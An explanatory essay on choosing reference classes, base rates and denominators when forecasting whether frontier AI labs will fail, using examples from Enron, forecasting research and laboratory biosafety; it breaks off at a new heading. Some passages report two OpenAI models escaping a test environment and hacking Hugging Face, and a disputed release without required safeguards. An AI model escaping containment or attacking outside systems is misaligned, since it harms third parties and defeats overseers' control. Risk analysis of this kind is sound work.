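# Choosing reference classes when arguing about whether frontier AI labs will fail

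## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who try to predict whether the leading AI companies will handle their technology safely often argue from the record of other organizations and people, such as a bankrupt energy trader, a rocket inventor, or the crew of a nuclear aircraft carrier. Forecasting research gives this habit some support, since predictions based on similar past cases are often more accurate than those based on a close study of the case at hand. But an AI company resembles many kinds of organization in some respect, and those kinds have very different records.

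*What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Amy Winecoff, 2024) compares AI companies to Enron, the American energy and commodities firm that collapsed in 2001. Winecoff traces the collapse to a culture that prized competition and risk-seeking over risk management, and thinks AI companies are likewise investing too little in managing risk. Winecoff argues that they can still avoid Enron's fate if they change how they work.

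*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists inventors and scientists who harmed themselves through their own work or mistakes. One is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. If it is ordinary for people to harm themselves this way, we don't need a special theory to explain why engineers would build something that could kill them and everyone else.

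Raemon's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) discusses high reliability organizations, which run a hazardous technology for a long time with very few serious accidents. The original studies covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Raemon suggests that AI companies could borrow some of these organizations' habits, but cautions that AI research gives much slower feedback. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had been more optimistic in 2021, writing that with the safety practices of other engineering fields "we'll get there". *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) quotes and disputes Achiam's remark.

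Taken at face value, these comparisons lead to different forecasts. Someone who starts from Enron should expect companies that publish fine principles, ignore their critics and end in scandal unless they reform in time. Someone who starts from the inventors should expect disaster as the normal result. The aircraft carrier suggests that a company with the right training and habits could go for decades without a disaster. None of the three comes with a failure rate, and two of them are conditional forecasts that depend on whether a company reforms. They also concern different outcomes. Winecoff worries about harmful incidents, public relations disasters and enforcement agencies, while Yudkowsky and Soares write about human extinction. Some of the disagreement may therefore disappear once the terms are defined.

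### Which companies count

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the computing threshold is fixed, it covers companies that have trained very big models, whether or not their models are still among the most capable.

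Ordinary usage is looser. In late 2026 the term always covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which offer the strongest models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on "leading AI companies", adds six more: Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes), the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral of France. Winecoff uses "AI companies" even more broadly, since some of the advice is for firms thinking about responsible AI for the first time. A claim that is true of that whole group may be false of the three or nine companies at the top.

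### Inside view and outside view

The standard example of forecasting from similar cases is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft of the textbook, and all the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years.

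Then Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a dean of education who was on the team, how other groups had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

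Four terms come out of this story.

- The *inside view* is a prediction from the details and causes at work in the case itself. The team had taken it when they counted the chapters still to write and recalled how fast the first ones had gone.
- The *outside view* is a prediction from how similar past cases turned out.
- A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the new one. Here it was the other curriculum teams that Fox remembered.
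- A *base rate* is the share of cases in a reference class that had the outcome in question, over a stated period or number of operations. Here it was 40 percent for never finishing.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point that the forecaster should adjust using details of the case. If we know only that a woman lives in New York City, we guess that she is of average height for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, we guess higher. Similarly, Fox's remark that the curriculum team was a little below average made a grim forecast slightly worse.

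Fox had all the information beforehand and still wrote down an estimate of about two years. In a 2007 talk, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman explains that the outside view feels unnatural because it requires people to set aside what they know about their own plan and see themselves as one point in a distribution.

The reference class was also narrow. Kahneman asked Fox about teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the stage Kahneman's team had reached. This excluded groups that gave up in the first month, and including them would presumably have raised the share of failures. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman admits that the survey fell short of scientific standards and calls the accuracy of its forecast a fluke. The general argument for the outside view is only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer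 lies. Kahneman grants in the talk that there are "many difficulties in determining the reference class", and the choice is much less clear for a frontier lab than it was for a curriculum team, where it was fairly plain.

People also use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions, among other senses, the contrast between relying on one's own reasoning and giving weight to other people's conclusions. Adopting the median answer from a survey of AI researchers would be an outside view in that sense, even though it uses no past cases or base rate.

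### Four things that "failure" can mean

A base rate is always a rate of something, and in arguments about frontier labs the something tends to shift. At least four outcomes go by the name of failure:

1. The company deceives its investors or the public. This is the sense in which Enron is famous.
2. The company breaks its own safety commitments, for instance by releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised.
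3. The company causes a serious accident, through its own mistakes or through a model that slips out of its control.
4. The company causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, up to and including human extinction.

California's statute distinguishes the first three kinds of failure. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." Its term for the last kind of failure, "catastrophic risk," can mislead. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of property damage. Eight billion people are now alive, so two forecasters who both expect a "catastrophe" may differ by a factor of 160 million in the number of people they expect to be harmed.

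The second kind also has an unclear boundary, because people can disagree about whether rewriting a pledge amounts to breaking it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to stop development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. (Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share the concern.) The statute treats rewriting differently from breaking, and lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Counting rewriting as failure would already include four of the nine companies in the index, while counting only breaches requires looking at individual cases,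 which can be hard to settle.

One such case also shows how a company can fail in one sense and not in another. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against a misbehaving model that the framework requires at that level. Beatrice Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not found that ability in the model, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

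If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke a safety commitment, but Nolan's article reports no accident that followed from it. An accident can also happen without a broken commitment. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an accident that OpenAI disclosed.

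Evidence about one kind of failure therefore needs a further premise before it supports a forecast of another. A little probability makes the gap visible. Let D stand for a lab deceiving the public and C for its causing a civilization-scale catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D)

where P(C | D) is the probability of catastrophe given that the lab is deceptive, and P(C | not D) the probability given that it is honest. The history of corporate fraud can inform P(D), the probability of deception. It has nothing to offer on the other two quantities. If honest and deceptive labs were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, P(D) would drop out of the sum altogether, and Enron would have no bearing on the matter.

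That extreme is unlikely, since a company willing to mislead outsiders about its test results may well have managers who do not want to hear about bad ones. But this claim about how deception leads to disaster needs its own evidence. Good records call for the same caution. A navy that has run reactors for decades without a serious accident has shown that it can prevent reactor accidents, but not that it is candid with the public or could cope with a kind of accident nobody has seen.

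### Why people look outside the industry

These difficulties would matter less if frontier labs had a long record of their own. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) that safety engineers normally have years or decades of data on past failures, and detailed causal models of the process they are assessing. There is no record of earlier attempts at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from which to calculate a failure rate. Even the labs' written safety plans are recent. The engineer noted in December 2025 that the first "responsible scaling" framework, a company's plan for matching safeguards to its models' growing abilities, was only two years old.

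The companies are also young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and no frontier lab has caused a civilization-scale catastrophe. That record is limited evidence of safety, because a company with a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe each year would still have about a 60 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without one (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). If the catastrophe is human extinction, no one could ever observe a record that includes it, because no one would survive.

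Some people close to the technology have estimated the risk from the inside view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" at the scale of human civilization between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both in the supplement and regard such figures as guesses. They draw a comparison with bridge contractors, in which a veteran who says that one project in five overruns may be reporting a base rate, but a first-time contractor who puts the chance of trouble at 20 percent, at worst, is mostly trying to sound reassuring. They take the lack of grounding as a further reason for alarm. It is at least a reason for wider uncertainty, and they concede that a loosely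 grounded estimate can err in either direction.

Kahneman's team had a colleague who knew how other groups had done at the same task. There is no comparable record of companies building superintelligence, so forecasters use one from energy trading, rocketry or the navy, and then have to defend that choice.

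## Why the same lab can be given very different failure rates

The difficulty of judging one case by the records of others is much older than AI. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn pointed out that every person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. One of his examples was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Smith's chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether we class him with Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or people with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class.

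Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it exactly. Let F be a yes-or-no property, such as having a serious accident within ten years, and let S₁ and S₂ be two classes of cases. If the classes are large enough, we can measure how common F is in each, written Pr(F | S₁) and Pr(F | S₂). We can't measure the probability of F for a single case e, because e happens only once. The problem arises when e belongs to both classes, neither class contains the other, and

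Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂).

If one class did contain the other, we could at least prefer the smaller one.

Their worked example is Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle that L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. Of a thousand people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we treat him as one of the thousand attendees, 0.1 if we treat him as a Scout, and 0.33 if we treat him as a Canadian.

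The counts in this version happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, which can only be Alfred. Someone who knew just the three percentages couldn't work this out. People who argue about AI companies are usually in that position, since they have at best a rough percentage for each class and no list of members to check for overlaps.

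Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem also arises for people who don't define probability as frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about Alfred should determine it. Theories on which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, or how strongly a physical set-up tends to produce a result, require a similar choice. Some theories avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. For example, a theory that requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another has no reference class problem, but it also allows any figure for Alfred. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who reads probabilities as degrees of belief about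 one patient must still choose which objective considerations to base them on.

### Trying the proposed solutions on a lab

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues illustrate this in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996) with a patient, Eric, who has jaundice. If 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and we know nothing more specific, our degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis should be 0.8. The researchers find this sensible in simple cases, but point out that "suitable" is hard to define.

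For OpenAI, the narrowest class with more than one member is roughly the frontier labs. There are between three and nine of them, depending on who is counting, and their records are short. To get better statistics we have to widen the class, which we can do in several ways. OpenAI is a software company, a fast-growing company and an organization that handles a hazardous technology, and none of these classes contains the others. The philosopher Thorn explains in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that Reichenbach's advice in such a case was to make no judgment. The remedy is to collect data on the overlap, but fast-growing software companies that handle a hazardous technology are more or less the handful of labs we started with.

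Taken literally, the advice also leads to a class with one member, because the narrowest class that contains OpenAI is OpenAI alone. The frequency of failure in that class can only be zero or one. To solve this, the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed that vague information about a narrow class should not override precise information about a broad one, as long as the two are compatible. If 25 percent of Californians have a degree, and we know only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10 and 40 percent, we may use 25 percent for a southern Californian. Thorn thinks the rule allows some inferences that it should block, but it is still of some use here. Suppose we know from the labs' own record only that their yearly rate of serious accidents is between 0 and 5 percent. We could then use a broader class that includes the labs if its rate were 2 percent, but not if it were 10 percent.

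Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, proposed using a homogeneous class, meaning one that we cannot subdivide in any way that changes the probability. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody could find or even verify such a class with finite data, because the requirement covers every possible subdivision. The problem is worse for small classes. If four of twenty companies failed, some irrelevant trait, such as the founder's month of birth, will probably separate the failures from the rest fairly well, so the class will look divisible even if it isn't. We could consider only relevant traits, but identifying them requires a theory of what makes companies fail, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

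Thorn is more hopeful about direct inference, the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. Thorn says that people who call the reference class problem decisive typically just describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. When two classes have different rates, we can often still conclude that the probability lies somewhere between them. For Alfred, that is between 0.1 and 0.33. We can ignore the 0.99 rate for rodeo attendees, because Scouts at the rodeo and Canadians at the rodeo are both narrower classes.

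Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, goes further and derives a single number. Pair every Scout with every Canadian, and keep only the pairs in which both paid or neither did. There are 9 × 2 = 18 pairs in which both paid and 1 × 1 = 1 in which neither did, so the probability that Alfred failed to pay is 1/19, or about 5 percent. If the two classes have rates a and b, the general formula is

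ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

This is hard to accept for rare failures. Suppose a lab belongs to one class in which 10 percent of members have a disaster and another in which 5 percent do. The formula gives 0.6 percent, which is lower than either rate, because it treats 50 percent as neutral and counts any lower rate as evidence against a disaster. But if only 1 percent of companies in general have such a disaster, membership in either class is evidence of higher risk. A rival rule by John Pollock takes the general rate into account and gives 37 percent. Thorn objects that Pollock's rule uses the rate among all objects whatsoever and can give peculiar results. With two classes at 50 percent and a general rate of 1 percent, it gives 99 percent. The two rules differ by a factor of about sixty for our imaginary lab, so the choice of formula, like the choice of class, can greatly change the estimate.

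Any version of direct inference also has to exclude artificial classes. Thorn's example is the class made up of a dachshund called Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. The class is narrow and has excellent statistics, but using it to predict how long Flint will live would be absurd. Nobody would openly propose the class made up of OpenAI and every company that collapsed in a scandal, but a list of comparisons chosen to fit a conclusion can come close to it.

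### One forecast and many forecasts

People who make thousands of forecasts are in a better position, as Roth and Tolbert show. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both fit the past data equally well, but they often disagree. For one group of 1,000 patients, model A always predicts a clearly higher risk than model B, and their average predictions are 30 percent and 20 percent. Whatever share of these patients returns, at least one model must be off by at least 5 percentage points on average. If 290 return, B was 9 points too low for this group, and the hospital can correct B's predictions for it. The hospital then looks for another group on which the models disagree.

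Each correction reduces the models' squared error by some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. When it does, the two models' predictions rarely differ by much. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, the predictions should end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points.

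A forecaster who compares frontier AI labs to Enron will give them a different failure rate from one who compares them to an aircraft carrier. Because there are so few labs, it might take decades to see enough outcomes to show which forecast was further off. Nine labs observed for ten years would supply 90 lab-years of data.

Labs run huge numbers of tests and conversations, so it may become possible to measure how often their safeguards fail in minor ways, much as hospitals measure readmissions. But a forecast of a civilization-scale catastrophe at one lab is much more like the question about Alfred.

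Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. In Höltgen's view, a probability comes from a prediction method and is not a property of the event. Someone decides what to look at, then uses a table or model to turn that into a number. Angelina Jolie said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, presumably by looking up data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who used other categories could have reached another figure, and neither would have been the one true probability.

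Höltgen's criterion is calibration, which means that the predicted probabilities for a set of events add up to the number of those events that happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a probability of 60 percent, about sixty should occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so we should choose one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

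This is good advice for an insurer, who needs to know how many customers will make a claim but not which ones. It is less helpful with labs. Höltgen grants that we can't expect calibration when we make only a few predictions about especially grave events, and suggests that it may then be sensible to be more averse to risk. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to trust the next prediction, but the argument for this depends on past and future cases being draws from the same population. The two forecasters disagree about whether a frontier lab belongs to the same population as Enron, so they still have to settle which reference class to use.

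### What to divide the failures by

People who agree on a reference class can still quote very different failure rates for it, because there is often more than one reasonable way to measure exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity over which we count failures, such as company-years, flights or reactor-years.

American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are a convenient example. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the Centers for Disease Control received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven described laboratory-acquired infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. In 2010 about 10,600 workers had approved access to these pathogens. In 2008 the country had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. If we assume both numbers held for all seven years, we can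 express the eleven infections in four ways.

| Exposure | Rate of infection |
|---|---|
| The whole country, per year | 1.6 |
| Per laboratory-year | 1 in 870 |
| Per worker-year | 1 in 6,800 |
| Per reported release | 1 in 58 |

The laboratory figure is especially rough because many level 3 laboratories don't work with these agents. But all four ways of counting are legitimate. A technician considering a job would want the rate per worker, and a health minister would want the national total.

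Rates with different denominators are easy to compare wrongly. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, quotes several estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection data for level 3 laboratories to estimate 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. Data from another source gave 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year. For a laboratory with ten workers, the worker-year figure implies about 0.5 to 6 percent a year, at least fifty times the first estimate.

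The virologist Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own experiments, and concluded that such a pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years. He had in effect narrowed the class to laboratories like his own, which had few accident statistics, so his answer depended heavily on how much he thought the precautions helped.

Suppose six AI labs each release twenty models a year for ten years, and one of them has a serious accident. The failure rate is then 17 percent per lab, 1.7 percent per lab-year, and 0.08 percent per release. To use any of these figures in a forecast, we need some idea of what causes accidents. If every release carries its own risk, a lab that doubles its releases roughly doubles its yearly risk. If accidents come from managers who ignore warnings, the number of releases may hardly matter. And if the danger grows with the abilities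 of the models, data from 2016 is poor evidence about 2026, whichever denominator we choose.

People can also talk past each other because one means a single lab and the other means the whole industry. Imagine five labs, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and suppose that these chances are independent. One lab has about an 18 percent chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.98^10). For the industry to get through the decade, all fifty lab-years have to pass without a failure, so the chance of at least one is

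1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

A person who says "2 percent a year" and a person who says "64 percent" may therefore agree completely.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* makes the same point about pandemics. The risk from one facility in one year is probably low, but much higher over many facilities and years. As of 2017, fourteen laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates per laboratory-year, the chance that at least one of the fourteen starts a pandemic within ten years is between 1.4 and 13 percent.

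*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* scales a US estimate up to the whole world. An earlier report had put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident with this type of research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. The paper doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the research, which gives a worldwide yearly chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent.

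Independence is a strong assumption for AI labs, which hire from the same pool of people, use similar methods and compete for the same customers. If their failures were perfectly correlated, so that in any year either all five labs failed or none did, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would drop from 64 to 18 percent. Weaker correlation gives a figure in between. Suppose there is an even chance that the labs' shared approach is perfectly safe or that it carries a risk of 4 percent per lab per year. The average risk is still 2 percent per lab per year, but the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^50), or about 44 percent.

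Correlation between failures makes a decade without any failure more likely. That is good when the failure in question is extinction, because all that matters then is whether it happens at all. For accidents that society can survive, correlation also means that several may happen together, leaving no time to learn from the first.

### What a clean record can show

If six labs go ten years without a catastrophe, their observed failure rate is zero, but their true rate could still be quite high. Let p be the chance of failure in each organization-year. The chance of seeing no failures in 60 organization-years is (1 − p)^60. We can ask how large p would have to be for such a record to be surprising, in the sense that it would occur only one time in twenty:

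(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049.

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore still about 3/60, or 5 percent a year. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3/n when there are no failures in n trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The bound marks how much risk the record leaves open, and the actual risk may be far lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent a year would require 3,000 organization-years without a failure. Similarly, none of the eleven laboratory infections spread, but with so few cases the bound on the chance of spreading is still about a quarter. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* likewise reports no evidence of infection among exposed laboratory workers, and cautions that its small sample limits the conclusions.

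The rule also assumes that the risk is the same in every trial. Early AI models could do very little, so the years labs spent on them may provide almost no evidence about catastrophes. If a catastrophe was possible in only ten of our 60 organization-years, the bound rises to about 26 percent a year.

Even if no company has ever caused a global catastrophe, predicting one doesn't necessarily mean ignoring the outside view, because the upper bound on the base rate depends on which companies we include. Whether the count is zero depends on the definition, since tobacco and leaded gasoline did enormous harm over many decades, but suppose we count only sudden catastrophes. If we include all companies and they have accumulated a hundred million company-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100 million per year, which is negligible. But nearly all of those companies would be shops,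 farms and workshops that couldn't have caused a global catastrophe. If we include only companies with a technology that could kill a billion people, and suppose that these have accumulated 300 company-years, the bound is 1 percent a year.

The skeptic can reasonably reply that the only reason to leave out the shops and farms is that they couldn't have caused a catastrophe, and whether frontier labs could is part of the dispute. The skeptic can also point to earlier technologies that people feared would cause disaster, which may form another reference class with many cases where no disaster happened.

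The skeptic can add that little constrains estimates for unprecedented events. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 3 percent from an engineered pandemic and 0.01 percent from a natural one. Neither has ever happened, so the 300-fold difference has to come from an inside view of what people might build and release, not from a count of past catastrophes.

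The absence of past catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety from some outcomes than from others. If a company had killed a billion people, billions of survivors could have recorded it, so the lack of any such event counts in favor of safety, but only to the extent that past activity could have caused one. The absence of a past extinction doesn't count in the same way, because no one would have been left to record it.

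We can also estimate the chance of something unprecedented by breaking it into steps and counting the ones that do occur. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, including smallpox in Britain in the 1970s and SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, so analysts can start from those accidents and estimate how likely one is to grow into a pandemic. The two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 could be a similar starting point for estimates about AI. The later steps still need assumptions, though, and Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years shows how much those assumptions can change the answer.

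## Cherry-picking and how to test for it

Cherry-picking means choosing cases because their outcomes support a conclusion and treating them as a fair sample of their class. A historian can write about five bankruptcies without cherry-picking, since readers won't take them as a measure of how often firms go bankrupt. It would be cherry-picking if the historian concluded from those five that ambitious firms usually go bankrupt.

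An honest author can produce a list of cases that is just as unfair as a deliberately selected one. In deliberate selection, the author leaves out known cases that turned out the other way. In selection by fame, the author lists every case that comes to mind, but disasters come to mind more easily than quiet successes. Most people can name a nuclear power plant that had a serious accident, but few could name ten that didn't. In selection on the outcome, a researcher chooses cases because they failed, or because they succeeded, and then draws lessons about the causes. Researchers often do this openly, since studying disasters seems the natural way to learn why they happen.

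All of these situations affect the numbers in the same way. If a failure is k times as likely as a success to get onto the list, the odds of failure on the list will be about k times the odds in the whole class. Suppose 3 percent of a class fails, so the odds are 3 to 97, and a failure is a hundred times as likely to make the list. The odds on the list are then 300 to 97, and about 76 percent of the listed cases are failures. A reader can't recover the 3 percent without knowing k, and people who list famous disasters rarely have an estimate of it.

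### What a list of failures leaves out

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains what goes wrong when researchers choose cases by their outcome. Someone who studies only fast-growing countries can find out what those countries have in common, but this is "only half the information needed". The researcher also needs to know whether slow-growing countries lack it.

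Scholars had often studied five successful industrializing countries: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their labor movements, and many scholars concluded that this helped their economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the larger sample, which included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative. Geddes notes that a test this simple can't refute the theory, since other factors might hide a real effect.

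Choosing countries by region can favor a particular outcome, even though region seems neutral. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year in this period, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing East Asia was close to choosing fast growth. Similarly, someone who takes comparisons for AI companies from business ethics textbooks has mostly chosen scandals, even without looking up any outcomes.

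Some studies include both successes and failures but use them to test only part of the argument. Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, based mainly on France, Russia and China, holds that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. Skocpol used comparison cases such as Prussia and Japan to check other parts of the theory, but not this one. Geddes checked it in nine Latin American countries whose social structure roughly met the theory's conditions. These countries had lost eight wars in which they were invaded or lost territory, and a revolution followed within twenty years in only one case, Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. A writer on AI companies could leave a similar gap by comparing the cultures of failed and successful firms without checking whether the successful ones faced less commercial pressure.

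The choice of a final year can also determine the conclusion. Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's competing interest groups would eventually learn to bring inflation under control. His study ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 84 percent in 1955 to 5 and 10 percent in the last two years. Inflation then rose again, and Geddes finds no sign in the later figures that anyone had learned to control it. A company's safety record can likewise look very different depending on whether it ends the year before an accident or the year after.

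### How much a shared trait tells us

An invented example shows how little we can learn from the failures alone. Of 1,000 ambitious firms, 30 fail disastrously. Of those 30, 27 (90 percent) had lofty mission statements, as did 776 (80 percent) of the other 970. A researcher who studies only the failures warns that such statements are a sign of coming disaster, unaware that they are almost as common among the other firms.

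| | Lofty mission statement | No such statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed disastrously | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Did not | 776 | 194 | 970 |
| Total | 803 | 197 | 1,000 |

We can measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Let D stand for disaster and M for a lofty mission statement. Then

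P(M | D) / P(M | not D) = (27/30) / (776/970) = 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

By Bayes' rule, we get the odds of disaster for a firm with such a statement by multiplying the original odds by this ratio:

(30/970) × 1.125 = 27/776.

Odds of 27 to 776 equal a probability of 27/803, or about 3.4 percent. Learning that a firm has a lofty mission statement therefore raises its estimated chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 3.4 percent.

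The researcher was right that 90 percent of the disasters had the trait, but we can learn almost nothing about the risk from that. If all 970 of the other firms also had lofty statements, a firm with one would have a 2.7 percent chance of disaster, which is below average. If 97 of them did, the chance would be 22 percent. If none did, it would be 100 percent. To find out which is right, we have to look at firms that didn't fail.

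The table also supports a more alarming headline, that firms with a lofty statement were more than twice as likely to fail as firms without one. Only 3 of the 197 firms without one failed, or 1.5 percent. But most firms have such a statement, so having one hardly distinguishes a firm from the average. The difference may also be a coincidence. If mission statements were unrelated to failure, we would expect about 24 of the 30 failed firms to have one, and 27 or more would have one by chance about one time in eight.

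We can apply the same test to a whole list. Suppose either 3 percent or 1 percent of firms fail. If we draw five firms at random and all five fail, the likelihood ratio is (0.03/0.01)^5 = 243, which is very strong evidence for the higher rate. But suppose a critic searches 1,000 firms for five failures. About 30 firms would have failed at the higher rate and 10 at the lower, so the critic would almost certainly find five either way. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and the list doesn't help us decide which rate is correct.

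### When the failures are missing

Business writing tends to have the opposite bias. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell points out that the organizations we can observe at any time are the ones that survived when many others didn't, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. People who learn from this sample can come to believe that a practice improves performance when it doesn't.

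Marina Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell came to the idea. A seminar speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought failing spectacularly would also take these qualities, because a bad idea costs far more if its founder won't give up and keeps raising money for it.

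Suppose that 100 firms gamble and 100 play safe. Half of the gamblers double in value and the other half go bankrupt, while the cautious firms keep the same value. The average result is the same for both strategies. Someone who studies only the surviving firms will find 50 gamblers that doubled in value and 100 cautious firms that did not grow, and may conclude that gambling pays. Someone who studies only the bankrupt firms will find 50 gamblers and no cautious firms, and may conclude that gambling ruins companies.

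Frontier labs are survivors of a competition, so some of the habits they share may be risks that succeeded by luck. A lab that cut back on safety testing and had no accident would look efficient, at least for a while.

Denrell also warns that people describe the same behavior differently once they know how it turned out. According to Krakovsky, people call a decision visionary if it works out and reckless if it doesn't. If a researcher reports that failed companies had reckless leaders, the finding may be true only because the researcher judged the leaders reckless after their companies failed.

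### Reference class tennis

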